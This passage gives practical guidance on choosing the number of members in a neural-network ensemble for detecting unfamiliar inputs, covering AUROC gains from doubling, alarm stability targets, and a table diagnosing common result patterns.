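For ranking, the engineer can use the 1/*M* rule, under which doubling an ensemble raises the mean AUROC by as much as all further members together would. If the mean AUROC is 0.920 with five members and 0.926 with ten, an infinite ensemble would reach only about 0.932. The engineer can decide in advance on the smallest total gain that would justify adding more members, and stop once the last doubling gained less than that on every kind of unfamiliar input that matters.

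For an alarm with a fixed threshold, the engineer should set targets for the false-alarm rate, the detection rate and the share of alarms that a second ensemble repeats. If individual scores must be trustworthy, the engineer chooses an acceptable chance that a decision changes and the distance from the threshold at which that limit must hold, then calculates *M* from the formula above. In the example where five members give a 21% chance, getting below 5% takes 22 members. If that is too many, switching to a steadier score will probably help more than slightly enlarging the ensemble.

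If the results are still improving at ten members, training ten more networks gives two separate ensembles of ten, so the Spearman–Brown prediction for ten members can be replaced with a measurement. Repeating the whole test a few times with new pools will not settle small differences. Saran and colleagues, who used five seeds, note that even a result that goes the same way in all five has a 6.25% two-sided probability of occurring by chance.

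Some patterns in the results point to a problem other than the number of members:

| Result | Probable cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC is low and flat, and scores are repeatable | Members miss the same inputs | Use another score or more varied members |
| AUROC is high, but many alarms change | Scores near the threshold are noisy | Add members or use a steadier score |
| AUROC is high on obvious inputs and low on subtle ones | The score reacts only to large differences | Choose the score using the subtle inputs |
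| One ensemble raises far more alarms than the other | Its scores are higher overall | Set a separate threshold for each ensemble |

ImageNet-O is an example of the first row, because switching to mutual information helped more there than adding members. In the second row, stopping because the AUROC curve is flat would be a mistake.

If the test shows that five members are enough for ranking but alarms still change too often, all ten can be deployed. They are already trained, so the larger ensemble needs only more storage and prediction time.
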